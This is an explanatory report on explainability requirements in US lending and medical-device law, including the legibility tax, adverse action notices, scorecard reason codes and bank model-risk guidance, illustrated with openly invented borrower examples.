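# Explainability rules in credit scoring and medicine, and what they suggest for requiring human-readable AI

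## What a readable model costs and how an institution can respond to a rule requiring one

Explainability rules are laws and supervisory expectations that require an organisation to explain the decisions it makes with a statistical model. Lending and medicine have both had such rules for a long time. A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons. Bank supervisors in the United States, Britain, Japan and elsewhere have told banks to understand the models they use. American medical-device law exempts some software from regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician using it can check the basis of its recommendations.

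A model that adds up a handful of points is easy to explain. A neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees is much harder, but on some tasks it predicts better. An institution under an explainability rule may therefore have to choose between the model that predicts best and one that people can read. Lenders have faced a version of this choice for about half a century, and it also comes up in proposals to require advanced AI systems to reason in terms people can follow.

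### Measuring the cost

The performance an institution gives up for readability is the legibility tax, a phrase that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used of language models trained to write maths solutions that a weaker checker could follow. For one task and one set of data:

legibility tax = performance of the best model of any kind − performance of the best readable model

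Comparing an opaque model with a readable one can overstate the accuracy lost by requiring readability. If the readable model is old or carelessly built, the comparison will show a loss that a better readable model would have avoided. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. The two models may also use different data. If the opaque model uses 500 variables and the readable one uses 20, some of the gap in accuracy may come from the extra data, and a readable model with access to the other 480 might close it.

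On a fixed dataset, the best readable model cannot be more accurate than the best model of any kind, because "any kind" includes readable models. In practice, the data rarely stay fixed. Rudin helped predict electrical grid failures in New York City, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any given dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

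Performance also needs a unit. For models that rank people by risk the usual one is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take five invented borrowers and two models:

| Borrower | What happened | Risk from opaque model | Risk from readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
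| Ann | defaulted | 40% | 35% |
| Ben | repaid | 30% | 30% |
| Cal | defaulted | 20% | 10% |
| Dee | repaid | 10% | 15% |
| Eve | repaid | 5% | 5% |

Two defaulters and three repayers make six pairs. The opaque model ranks Ann above all three repayers and Cal above two of them, so it gets five pairs right and its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The readable model also gets the pair of Cal and Dee wrong, so its AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. The legibility tax is the difference between the two AUCs, 1/6, or 0.17.

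Credit analysts often quote the Gini coefficient instead of AUC. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so chance scores 0. The two models have Ginis of 0.67 and 0.33, and the gap between them is 0.33. A gap in Gini is always twice the gap in AUC, so a study that reports Gini shows a larger gap than one that reports AUC, even for the same models.

Neither figure measures how much money the lender would lose. Suppose this lender refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 25%. Both models then refuse Ann and Ben and accept the other three, so the lender loses nothing by using the readable model, despite its much lower AUC. With a 12% cut-off, the lender would lose money because the readable model would accept Cal and refuse Dee. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every percentage in the table would leave it unchanged, but a lender that set its interest rates by those percentages would lose money.

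### One refusal, explained in two ways

An interpretable model is one whose own computation a person can follow, such as a points table, a short rule list or a sum of one-variable curves. A hypothetical applicant, Nina, missed one payment in the past year and owes 90% of the limit on her credit cards. Her first lender uses a rule list. It refuses anyone with two or more missed payments in the year, refuses anyone with one missed payment who also owes more than 75% of their limit, and accepts everybody else. The second rule is both the reason Nina was refused and the whole calculation. She can see that she would have got the loan with either no missed payments or a lower balance.

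Her second lender uses several hundred decision trees, which put Nina's risk at 18%, and refuses anyone above 10%. Nobody can usefully read the trees, but the lender can run them again on altered copies of her file. Her risk would be 6% with either an ordinary card balance or no missed payment, and 4% with both. From runs like these the lender can build a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after the model exists. One common method, the Shapley value, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can change. As Nina's risk rises from 4% to 18%, the high balance adds 2 percentage points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second. The same is true of the missed payment, so each has a Shapley value of 7 points.

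The arithmetic is right, and both factors did count against Nina. But a reader who takes 7 points as the effect of her card balance would expect her to be at 11% without it and still be refused, whereas the model would put her at 6% and accept her. The combination of the two factors led to the refusal, and adding up their separate contributions hides that. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model did in a given case. This explanation is faithful enough to identify the factors but not to advise Nina.

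Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations in general. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the lender would no longer need the original model, so any explanation used alongside the model must be wrong somewhere, and the person reading it cannot tell where. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race, though COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

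This shows that no such explanation is perfect, but imperfect ones may still be useful. How much error a rule can tolerate depends on what the explanation is for. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) add two practical problems. Small changes in the data can produce very different explanations, and there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They also describe a method that would have served Nina better, the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome.

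Readability comes in degrees. The 2021 review *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* counts as interpretable rule lists that a lawyer could probably use directly, but also tree ensembles under a monotonic constraint, which lets an input push the score in one direction only. It acknowledges that only advanced technical staff can understand the constrained ensembles. The legibility tax measured for a model that only specialists can read may be much lower than the tax for one that Nina can read.

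### Three kinds of rule

Some rules require an explanation of each decision. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant and give, or offer to give, the specific reasons. This duty can arise before anyone fills in a form. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that tells someone asking about a mortgage that it would not approve one because of a bankruptcy on their record has already denied an application. According to the 2021 lending review, the lender must name the factors it actually considered but need not explain how or why they counted, and the regulation prescribes no mathematical method for picking them. Nina's second lender could therefore name her card balance and her missed payment without saying anything about how they combined.

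Under other rules, supervisors expect an institution to understand its own model. The explanation is for the bank's managers, its validation staff and its supervisors, and the applicant may never see it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that many national guidelines of this kind never mention explainability but imply it in their provisions on documenting a model's logic, checking that it is conceptually sound and making sure the board can challenge it. These rules vary in force. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought-in model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. The current American guidance, set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the federal supervisor of national banks, creates no enforceable standards. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, and it does not cover generative or agentic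 AI.

Rules can also make exemptions and approval routes depend on reviewability. The FDA, the American medical regulator, bases its current guidance on a 2016 statute that removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). One condition, as summarized in the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software should enable a health professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, without relying primarily on them. A company can still build an opaque product, but it must then go through device regulation, and it can compare the cost of that process with the accuracy it would gain.

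### Four responses

An institution can respond to a rule requiring a readable model by using one and accepting any loss of accuracy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance for insurance supervisors from 2025 that includes this option, suggesting that insurers could deploy only simple, explainable systems.

An institution can also respond by using more accurate readable models. The 2021 lending review lists several families of them, including optimised rule lists and sums of curves fitted by modern methods. An opaque model is useful even if it never makes a decision, because its accuracy shows how much a readable model could still improve.

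A lender that prefers to keep its opaque model can explain it afterwards, as Nina's second lender did. This fits a duty to give reasons quite well, provided the reasons are accurate. It fits less well where supervisors want the bank itself to understand the model, because the bank must then understand both the model and the method that explains it.

The remaining response is to satisfy the regulator with other evidence, such as test results, instead of a readable model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest waivers for opaque models that perform unambiguously and significantly better than simple ones, provided the institution runs frequent stability tests, monitors outputs continuously and installs automatic shut-offs. Such evidence can reassure a supervisor, but a refused applicant still gets no reason for the decision.

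Institutions can combine these responses. A bank may put monotonic constraints on its decision trees and still need Shapley values to write its refusal letters. In that case, it helps to know whether the regulator relied on the constraints or the Shapley values.

Economists have tried to work out when a regulator should insist on simple models and when it should let lenders use opaque ones and inspect explanations of them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, start from a lender and a regulator who want different things from a model. Write f for the model the lender would choose, g for the one the regulator would choose, and err( ) for the squared error that remains after the best linear summary in terms of a few variables. If the summary uses the same variables in both cases, opaque models with inspection serve the regulator better whenever

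err(f − g) < err(g)

Inspection is the better choice when the regulator's disagreement with lenders is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. A regulator who wants a complicated model but disagrees with lenders on one point should inspect only that point.

One study tested constraints on lenders' models using about 300,000 American credit files, with 518 variables each, for a regulator who wants similar approval rates across ethnic groups. An unconstrained lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple regression cut the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. An opaque model under a general-purpose explanation constraint brought the gap down to 0.9 points, and a constraint aimed at group differences brought it close to zero.

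That is a serious argument for the third response, but it has two limits. First, the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, and a noticeably better readable model could be built, so the comparison overstates the legibility tax as defined above. Second, the explanation went to a regulator who could make the lender change its model, and an applicant would have learned nothing from it. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a related conclusion from a theoretical model of two competing firms, in which compulsory full explanation can leave both firms and customers worse off. The result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

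### Why a simple model is weak evidence that a rule worked

A bank that uses a simple model under an explainability rule might have chosen the same model without the rule. Let T be the legibility tax, meaning the performance lost by using a readable model. Let v be the value to the bank of each unit of performance, and s the amount it saves by running a simple model. Without a rule, the bank will still choose the readable model if v × T is less than s, so a rule changes the choice only when the lost performance is worth more than the savings.

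T may be small to begin with. Rudin argues that on structured data with meaningful variables, the kind most lenders hold, complex and simple methods often do not differ significantly in accuracy. The difference also tends to be small when data are limited, because a flexible model needs many examples of default or death to learn from, and a small lender or a single hospital may have only a few hundred.

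Short models can save a lot of money because they need fewer inputs, which means less data to collect and check and fewer chances for typing errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if clerks make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of the completed surveys will contain at least one. Stable explanations are also worth money. According to the 2021 lending review, updating a machine learning model with new data can change the explanation it gives for the same customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial institutions are themselves wary of models whose workings they do not know.

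Habit is hard to separate from regulation as a reason for keeping an old model. The 2021 review calls changing a lender's model governance "slow and arduous" because regulation prescribes much of it. An old scorecard, a model that adds up points for each attribute of a person, may survive because nobody wants to repeat the paperwork, and a rule that doesn't mention readability may be the reason for that paperwork.

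Asking firms does not settle whether a readability rule forces them to use worse models. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that companies may be protecting themselves from scrutiny when they defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system. The paper is about disclosure, but the same caution applies to model choice. A bank has an interest in blaming its regulator for an outdated model, and a vendor has an interest in insisting that only an opaque model is accurate enough. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does, and adds that no obvious business could profit from selling it.

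Better evidence comes from cases where the rule varies and little else does. If a lender scored the same files with an opaque model for marketing and a readable one for refusals, the rule on refusals would probably explain the difference. Repealing a rule can also provide evidence. American supervisors withdrew their 2011 model guidance in April 2026, so a bank that had kept simple models only because of that guidance now has a reason to change them. However, the bank still has a separate duty to tell refused applicants why they were refused.

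## US adverse action notices and the points-based scorecard

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, mainly to stop lenders discriminating against women. In 1976 it amended the act to extend the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, and to give refused applicants a right to the specific reasons for the refusal. The letter that states those reasons, or offers to provide them, is called an adverse action notice.

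A lender takes "adverse action" if it refuses credit outright, if it offers much less than the applicant asked for and the applicant turns the offer down, if it refuses a request for a higher credit limit, or if it worsens the terms of one customer's account. A lender that worsens the terms for a whole class of accounts does not have to give each customer its reasons. The lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It can give its reasons then, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them within 60 days.

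Congress let lenders with fewer than 150 applicants a year give their reasons orally, according to a White House file on the bill in the Ford Library (1976). The bill also raised the ceiling on punitive damages in class actions from $100,000 to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever was less. The higher ceiling mattered for notices because a lender that uses a form letter may give the same bad reason to thousands of people.

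A Senate report set out what Congress wanted from the requirement. The senators believed that lenders would be deterred from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". They also expected the reasons to show applicants where their credit standing was weak, such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job, and to let them correct any wrong information the lender had relied on. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later quoted this passage in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) and judged a lender's letter by it.

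These aims require different amounts of detail. To correct an error, an applicant only needs to know which item to check. To improve a future application, they also need some idea of the lender's standard. Deterrence may work even if the applicant understands nothing, as long as the lender expects that a lawyer or an examiner might compare its stated reasons with its files.

The Federal Reserve Board wrote the original Regulation B. A circular from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1976) describes the Board's proposal for the new notices, and the final regulation included a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. The Board reported that about 77% of the state member banks it examined in 1979 were violating Regulation B in some way, compared with 78% the year before. The violations included failing to disclose specific reasons, sending notices late and breaking the rules on signatures,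 so the figure doesn't show how many banks gave inadequate reasons.

### What counts as a specific reason

The CFPB took over the regulation in 2011, and its official commentary contains the detailed rules. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system gives points for the age of an applicant's car, and the lender denies the loan because of the car's age, the lender must give that reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear. A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It can decide how many reasons to list, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

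Some lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons they give for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an officer turns them down, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

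Lenders do not have to say how or why a factor counted, so the CFPB accepts a notice that gives "length of residence" as the reason, with no mention that the residence was too short. This is less than the senators had in mind, since their own examples were a *short* residence and a *recent* change of employment. Applicants can usually guess which way a factor counted, but with an unfamiliar one, such as the number of accounts they hold, they may not know whether the lender wanted more or fewer.

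The sample form makes it easy to give an inaccurate reason. A lender that considers only bank references, and ignores references from finance companies, must write "insufficient bank references". It may not tick the box marked "insufficient credit references" just because that is the closest option. The Board's warning about this took effect in April 1983 as part of an interpretation and remains in the regulation's appendix, according to a copy on CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026.

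Terry Fischl received an adverse action notice in 1980. He had applied for $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW, and the dealer passed the application to GMAC, the lending arm of General Motors. GMAC's credit supervisor decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and limited, and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on a mortgage, but GMAC's system did not count debts secured on property. The letter, which came six days later, gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient". It also marked the section about outside information as inapplicable, although GMAC had obtained a credit report on him. That report wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as past employment and recorded a Sears account in good standing as an inquiry.

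A trial court sided with GMAC, partly because the phrase resembled one on the Board's checklist. The Fifth Circuit reversed. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things, and the judges held that Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. GMAC had given him better reasons when he telephoned to ask, but the judges held that this did not make the letter adequate. They left damages to the trial court.

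Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, had already objected that the phrase leaves applicants to guess what "sufficient" means. In 1979 the Justice Department had obtained a consent judgment that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from using the phrase without stating how the references fell short.

GMAC's supervisor had relied on judgement, so *Fischl* did not settle how specific a reason from a scorecard must be. That question came up in *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), in the Eastern District of Missouri. The applicant argued that "type of credit reference" had not told her that her score was low because she had no major bank card or gas card. The judge acknowledged that *Fischl* supported her argument, but "type of credit reference" names a scored factor in the same way as "length of residence", which the Board had approved. The cases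 show a gap in the rule, because a lender can name a factor accurately and still leave the applicant unsure what was wrong.

### Choosing the reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard shows exactly how many points each factor contributed, but the lender still has to decide which factors counted most against the applicant. Suppose a lender uses this invented scorecard and accepts anyone with at least 120 points:

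| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Housing | Rents 15; owns 40 |
| Time at address | Under 2 years 10; 2 to 5 years 20; over 5 years 35 |
| Time in job | Under 2 years 10; 2 to 5 years 20; over 5 years 30 |
| Bank accounts | None 0; checking only 20; checking and savings 35 |
| Missed payments in past year | Two or more 0; one 25; none 55 |

Omar rents (15 points), moved to his address a year ago (10), and has been in the same job for six years (30). He has a checking account but no savings account (20), and he missed one payment last year (25). His score is 100, so the lender refuses him.

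The raw points are a poor guide to the reasons. Omar got 25 points for his payment record, his second-highest figure, but someone with no missed payments would have got 55. The lender therefore needs something to compare his points with. The commentary gives two acceptable methods, and both measure how far the applicant fell below an average on each factor. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the results for Omar are:

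| Factor | Omar's points | Average near pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 15 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Time at address | 10 | 16 | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Time in job | 30 | 18 | −12 | 21 | −9 |
| Bank accounts | 20 | 21 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 47 | 22 | 38 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 122 | 22 | 137 | 37 |

Compared with people who only just passed, Omar's main problem is his missed payment. Most of them rent, as he does, but nearly three-quarters missed no payments. Compared with all applicants, his main problem is housing. That group includes many homeowners who passed comfortably, and they raise the average points for housing. It also includes refused applicants with several missed payments, who lower the average points for payment record.

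If the lender lists two reasons, time at address is one of them under both comparisons. The other is missed payments when Omar is compared with applicants near the pass mark, and housing when he is compared with all applicants. Suppose the missed payment is a mistake in his credit file. Without it he would have scored 130 and got the loan, but a notice that named only housing and time at address would give him no reason to look for the mistake.

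The lender could avoid this by listing three reasons, and probably should. In the comparison with all applicants, Omar lost 13 points for the missed payment, barely fewer than for his time at address, so it would be hard to argue that only one of them was a principal reason. With three reasons, both methods produce the same factors in a different order. A fourth reason would add bank accounts, on which Omar was only 1 point below the people who just passed.

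The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example. A lender might compare Omar's points on each factor with the maximum possible. He falls 30 points short on missed payments, 25 on housing and 25 on time at address. This method identifies the same three factors, but the lender would have to check that it also gave similar results for its other applicants.

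In both comparisons, the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between Omar's total and the group's average total. This always happens with a scorecard because it only adds points. A clean payment record is worth 30 more points to Omar whether he rents or owns. The effects didn't add up this way for Nina's second lender in the earlier example, because in its model the effect of a missed payment depended on her card balance.

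Omar's lender still had to choose a comparison group, and the scorecard did not determine which one. A readable model lets a lender calculate each factor's contribution exactly, but more than one list of reasons can be faithful to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) similarly argues that the legal requirement to give faithful reasons leaves several choices open in notices for opaque models.

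Omar would not learn from any of these notices that he was 20 points short. He might open a savings account in response, which would raise his score to 115, and the lender would refuse him again.

### Key factors behind a credit score

Omar might still find the mistake in his file through a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). A lender that refuses someone wholly or partly because of information in a credit report must say so and identify the agency that supplied the report, even if the information is not unfavourable. The trial judge in Fischl's case against GMAC thought the duty did not apply because his report contained nothing adverse and he was refused for what was missing from it, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed. According to examination procedures from the Federal Reserve Board, the notice must also tell applicants that they can get a free copy of the report, and that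 the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the Act also covers some decisions based on information from other third parties and the lender's corporate affiliates.

If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, plus a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant was a key factor. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the ECOA reasons, because they explain only the score, which may be just one part of the lender's decision. Suppose Omar's lender had added points for a credit bureau score to its own scorecard. The bureau's factors might be a missed payment and a high card balance. They could not include his housing, because such scores use only credit history, but housing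 might still have been a principal reason for the refusal.

A lender can put both sets of information in one letter. The Federal Reserve Board's 2011 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, covers model notices that combine the two. Another law, the FACT Act, requires mortgage lenders that use credit-history scores to tell customers about the score and the reasons for it, as the bankers' website BankersOnline explains.

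The applicant may therefore get two lists of reasons, and they may not match. But the FCRA notice directs the applicant to the underlying data, which the ECOA notice may fail to do. An error may be visible in that data even if the lender's list of principal reasons doesn't mention it.

### Did the rule produce the scorecard?

The points-based scorecard predates the notice rule, so the rule did not create it, even though the commentary's methods fit it very well. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company, now known as FICO, in 1956, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*. They built their first commercial scorecards in 1958 for American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. Congress did not require lenders to give reasons until 1976.

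The early scorecards were simple for practical reasons. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, explains that the name is literal, since the first commercial ones were sheets of cardboard. A clerk could hardly have used a much more complicated model. Computers at the time also had little memory, so credit bureaus kept items such as the number of cards a person held and dropped vaguer judgements about how responsible someone seemed.

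Fair Isaac was an operations research firm, and Poon's dissertation, *What lenders see*, treats the scorecard as an example of military-inspired methods moving into civilian business after World War II. Lenders wanted to manage their own staff and costs. A FICO vice president told Marketplace that scoring let lenders decide consistently and track how much their decisions improved. FICO sells scores and so has an interest in this flattering account, but it fits the history. Lenders could pursue all of these aims without explaining anything to the applicant.

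Regulation B added a standard for how lenders built some scoring systems. A lender that wanted to score applicants' age had to use a system developed with sound statistical techniques, and had to develop or validate it on its own data, as BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* explains. This gave lenders a reason to replace home-made points tables with statistical ones. But the standard did not apply to systems that ignored age, so credit bureaus could later sell one score to many lenders. It also required statistical quality but not readability, so an opaque model could meet it.

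Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as any system that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" (quoted in Knight, 2020, *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA*). The definition does not require the system to add points. Only the two example methods in the commentary imply an additive scorecard, because they assume that every factor has its own score. The rule writers seem to have described the technology that lenders already had.

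The notice rule may still have helped scorecards to spread. The Board applied it equally to scoring and human judgement, but a lender with a scorecard could calculate its averages once and then let a clerk or computer pick the reasons for every refusal. A lender that relied on judgement needed each officer to record what had weighed against each applicant, or it might have to defend a letter like GMAC's in court. This would have given lenders another reason to adopt scoring, though its effect is hard to separate from the labour savings that were already attracting them.

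Legal and business writers of the time mostly compared scorecards with loan officers. Hsia (1978), in *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, described scoring as more efficient than judgement and arguably more equitable, but warned that it raised new legal issues. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, objected that a points system could be objective and still treat individuals arbitrarily. Both treated the scorecard as the advanced statistical method. The notice rule therefore probably required lenders to give up almost nothing in 1976, since they had no practical opaque model to use instead.

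Knight argues that the notice duty, which was no burden when Congress passed it, has become one now that better models exist. He calls it "fundamentally irreconcilable" with AI underwriting, which may use thousands of data points with no obvious link to credit, and says lenders may have to forgo the new methods unless Congress or regulators relax the duty. This is partly overstated, because the commentary already requires lenders to disclose factors whose relevance is unclear, such as the age of a car, so an odd reason can still be lawful. Knight's argument is stronger on the notice's educational purpose, since an applicant can't learn much from a reason that makes no sense to them, however accurate it is. Whether the duty has kept lenders on simple models depends on how much accuracy they would gain by switching, and on whether they can compute acceptable reasons for opaque models.

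### The law since 2025

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for adverse action even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately. Circular 2023-03, issued the next year, covered the proper use of the sample forms.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). Its reasons were general: it wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it did not think that firms' reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It did not argue that the circulars had misread the law on notices. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed both circulars as withdrawn in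 June 2026.

The duty that the circulars interpreted still applies under ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary, none of which contains an exception for complicated models. Lenders lost an explicit statement of how the regulator would apply the rules to algorithms, and the CFPB said it would not prioritise action against firms that depart from withdrawn guidance. Applicants can still sue, as Fischl did. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, published advice for consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

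A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. The amendment took effect on 21 July and ended the effects test, which had been in the regulation since 1977. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for claims based on the effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) points out that lenders are still barred from using a neutral factor as an intentional proxy for a protected characteristic, and that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still make them liable for unintended effects.

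The amendment did not change the duty to give notices, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) confirms. But it may have made the notices less useful against discrimination. Suppose that Omar's lender refuses far more applicants from one ethnic group because its members move house more often. Before July 2026, a notice that named time at address could have led a lawyer to a claim under the effects test. Under the amended regulation, the lawyer would have to show that the lender chose or applied the factor in order to disadvantage that group, and the notice contains no information about the lender's intention.

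The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the amendment, arguing that it conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB failed to respond properly to the comments it received. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the amendment while the case is pending.

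## US bank model risk guidance from 2011 to its replacement in 2026

A bank must tell applicants why it refused them a loan, but its supervisors are more concerned that a faulty model could lose the bank money. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on that risk, published as SR 11-7 by the Fed and Bulletin 2011-12 by the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

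The 2011 guidance made some models take much more work to approve than others, though it did not ban any type of model or expressly mention machine learning.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates, so both a points table and a neural network counted as models. The guidance defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. Even a sound model could therefore be risky if a bank used it on a product it was not built for. The agencies wrote that this risk rises with greater complexity, more uncertain inputs, broader use and larger potential impact.

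The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get it changed. These people need a reason to speak up, the technical skill to assess the model, and enough standing for the bank to listen. The agencies did not think a model's users could provide this challenge alone, because users rarely question a model whose results suit them. Banks therefore employ validators, who generally don't help build the model or have a stake in its approval.

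A validator's work had three parts. Evaluating conceptual soundness meant checking that the design made sense. The bank had to document its assumptions, data and mathematics, compare them with alternatives, and show that its choices were consistent with published research and sound industry practice. Ongoing monitoring meant checking that the model still worked as customers and markets changed. It included reviewing overrides, because if staff often overrule a model and get better results, the model probably has a fault. Outcomes analysis meant comparing the model's forecasts with what borrowers later did.

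A bank can compare a model's forecasts with actual defaults without knowing how the model made them, but it is hard to judge the model's conceptual soundness without understanding its design. The guidance asked for all three parts of validation, so a good forecasting record could not replace an understanding of the model. If a validator found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to restrict it tightly, until it had fixed them. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model.

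### A scorecard and a tree model in front of a validator

Suppose Priya, a validator at a large bank, receives two candidate models for scoring credit card applications. One is a logistic scorecard with 12 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. The other is a boosted-tree model with 300 inputs, which adds up the outputs of 400 small decision trees. The software built the trees one at a time, each to correct errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree applies up to three yes-or-no tests in sequence.

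Priya starts with the inputs. The scorecard has 12, and its developers can defend each one. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), developers of traditional models generally avoid closely correlated inputs because the correlation makes it unclear how much each one contributes to the prediction. The tree model has less need to avoid them, so its 300 inputs might include missed payments over 30, 90 and 120 days. For that model, Priya has to check the quality and relevance of 25 times as many inputs, many of which overlap.

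Priya then looks at what each model does with its inputs. Suppose the scorecard gives each missed payment a weight of 0.7. One more missed payment then multiplies any applicant's odds of default by e^0.7, or about 2. Priya can ask whether a doubling is plausible and compare it with published research. She can cover the whole model by checking each of its 12 weights this way.

The trees don't assign a single number to a missed payment. A tree with three levels of questions can have four different questions at the third level, each reached by a different route, so 400 trees can contain up to 1,600 combinations of three inputs. Some of these will make sense. For example, FinRegLab says a missed payment on a card the customer rarely uses may be a much weaker sign of trouble than one on a card in constant use. It also notes that people who use an average share of their credit limit may be safer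 than those who hardly borrow or are nearly at the limit. Other combinations may be accidents of the training data. Priya cannot find a published paper to support each of the 1,600, so she has to rely on charts, tests and explanation tools.

The guidance also called for sensitivity analysis where appropriate, which meant changing inputs slightly, changing several together and trying extreme values. Priya can already see most of what such tests would show from the scorecard's weights. To test the trees, she has to run altered copies of many applicants' files through them. Suppose she raises everybody's card balance by 2% of their limit and finds that the predicted risk falls for 300 of 10,000 applicants. The pattern may be real, or the model may have fitted noise. If nobody can tell which, the developers could add a monotonic constraint so that a higher balance can never lower the predicted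 risk. That would make it a materially different model, and Priya would have to repeat her tests.

Outcomes analysis differs much less between the two models. Suppose each predicts that 4% of 10,000 new accounts will default, which is 400 accounts. If defaults are independent, chance would usually keep the total between about 360 and 440, so the bank would need to investigate a total of 470 whichever model it had used. The guidance told banks to find out whether such a miss came from an omitted factor, a mistake about how factors combine, a wrong assumption that effects are straight-line, or chance. The second and third causes are typical faults of a scorecard, and trees are good at avoiding them. A validator following the guidance could therefore object that a scorecard was too simple.

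After a model was approved, the guidance asked banks to review it at least once a year and to validate any material change. If a bank used Shapley values to understand a tree-based model, it also had to decide how far to trust those values. FinRegLab reports that a few banks put their choice of explanation tool through the same risk process as the model.

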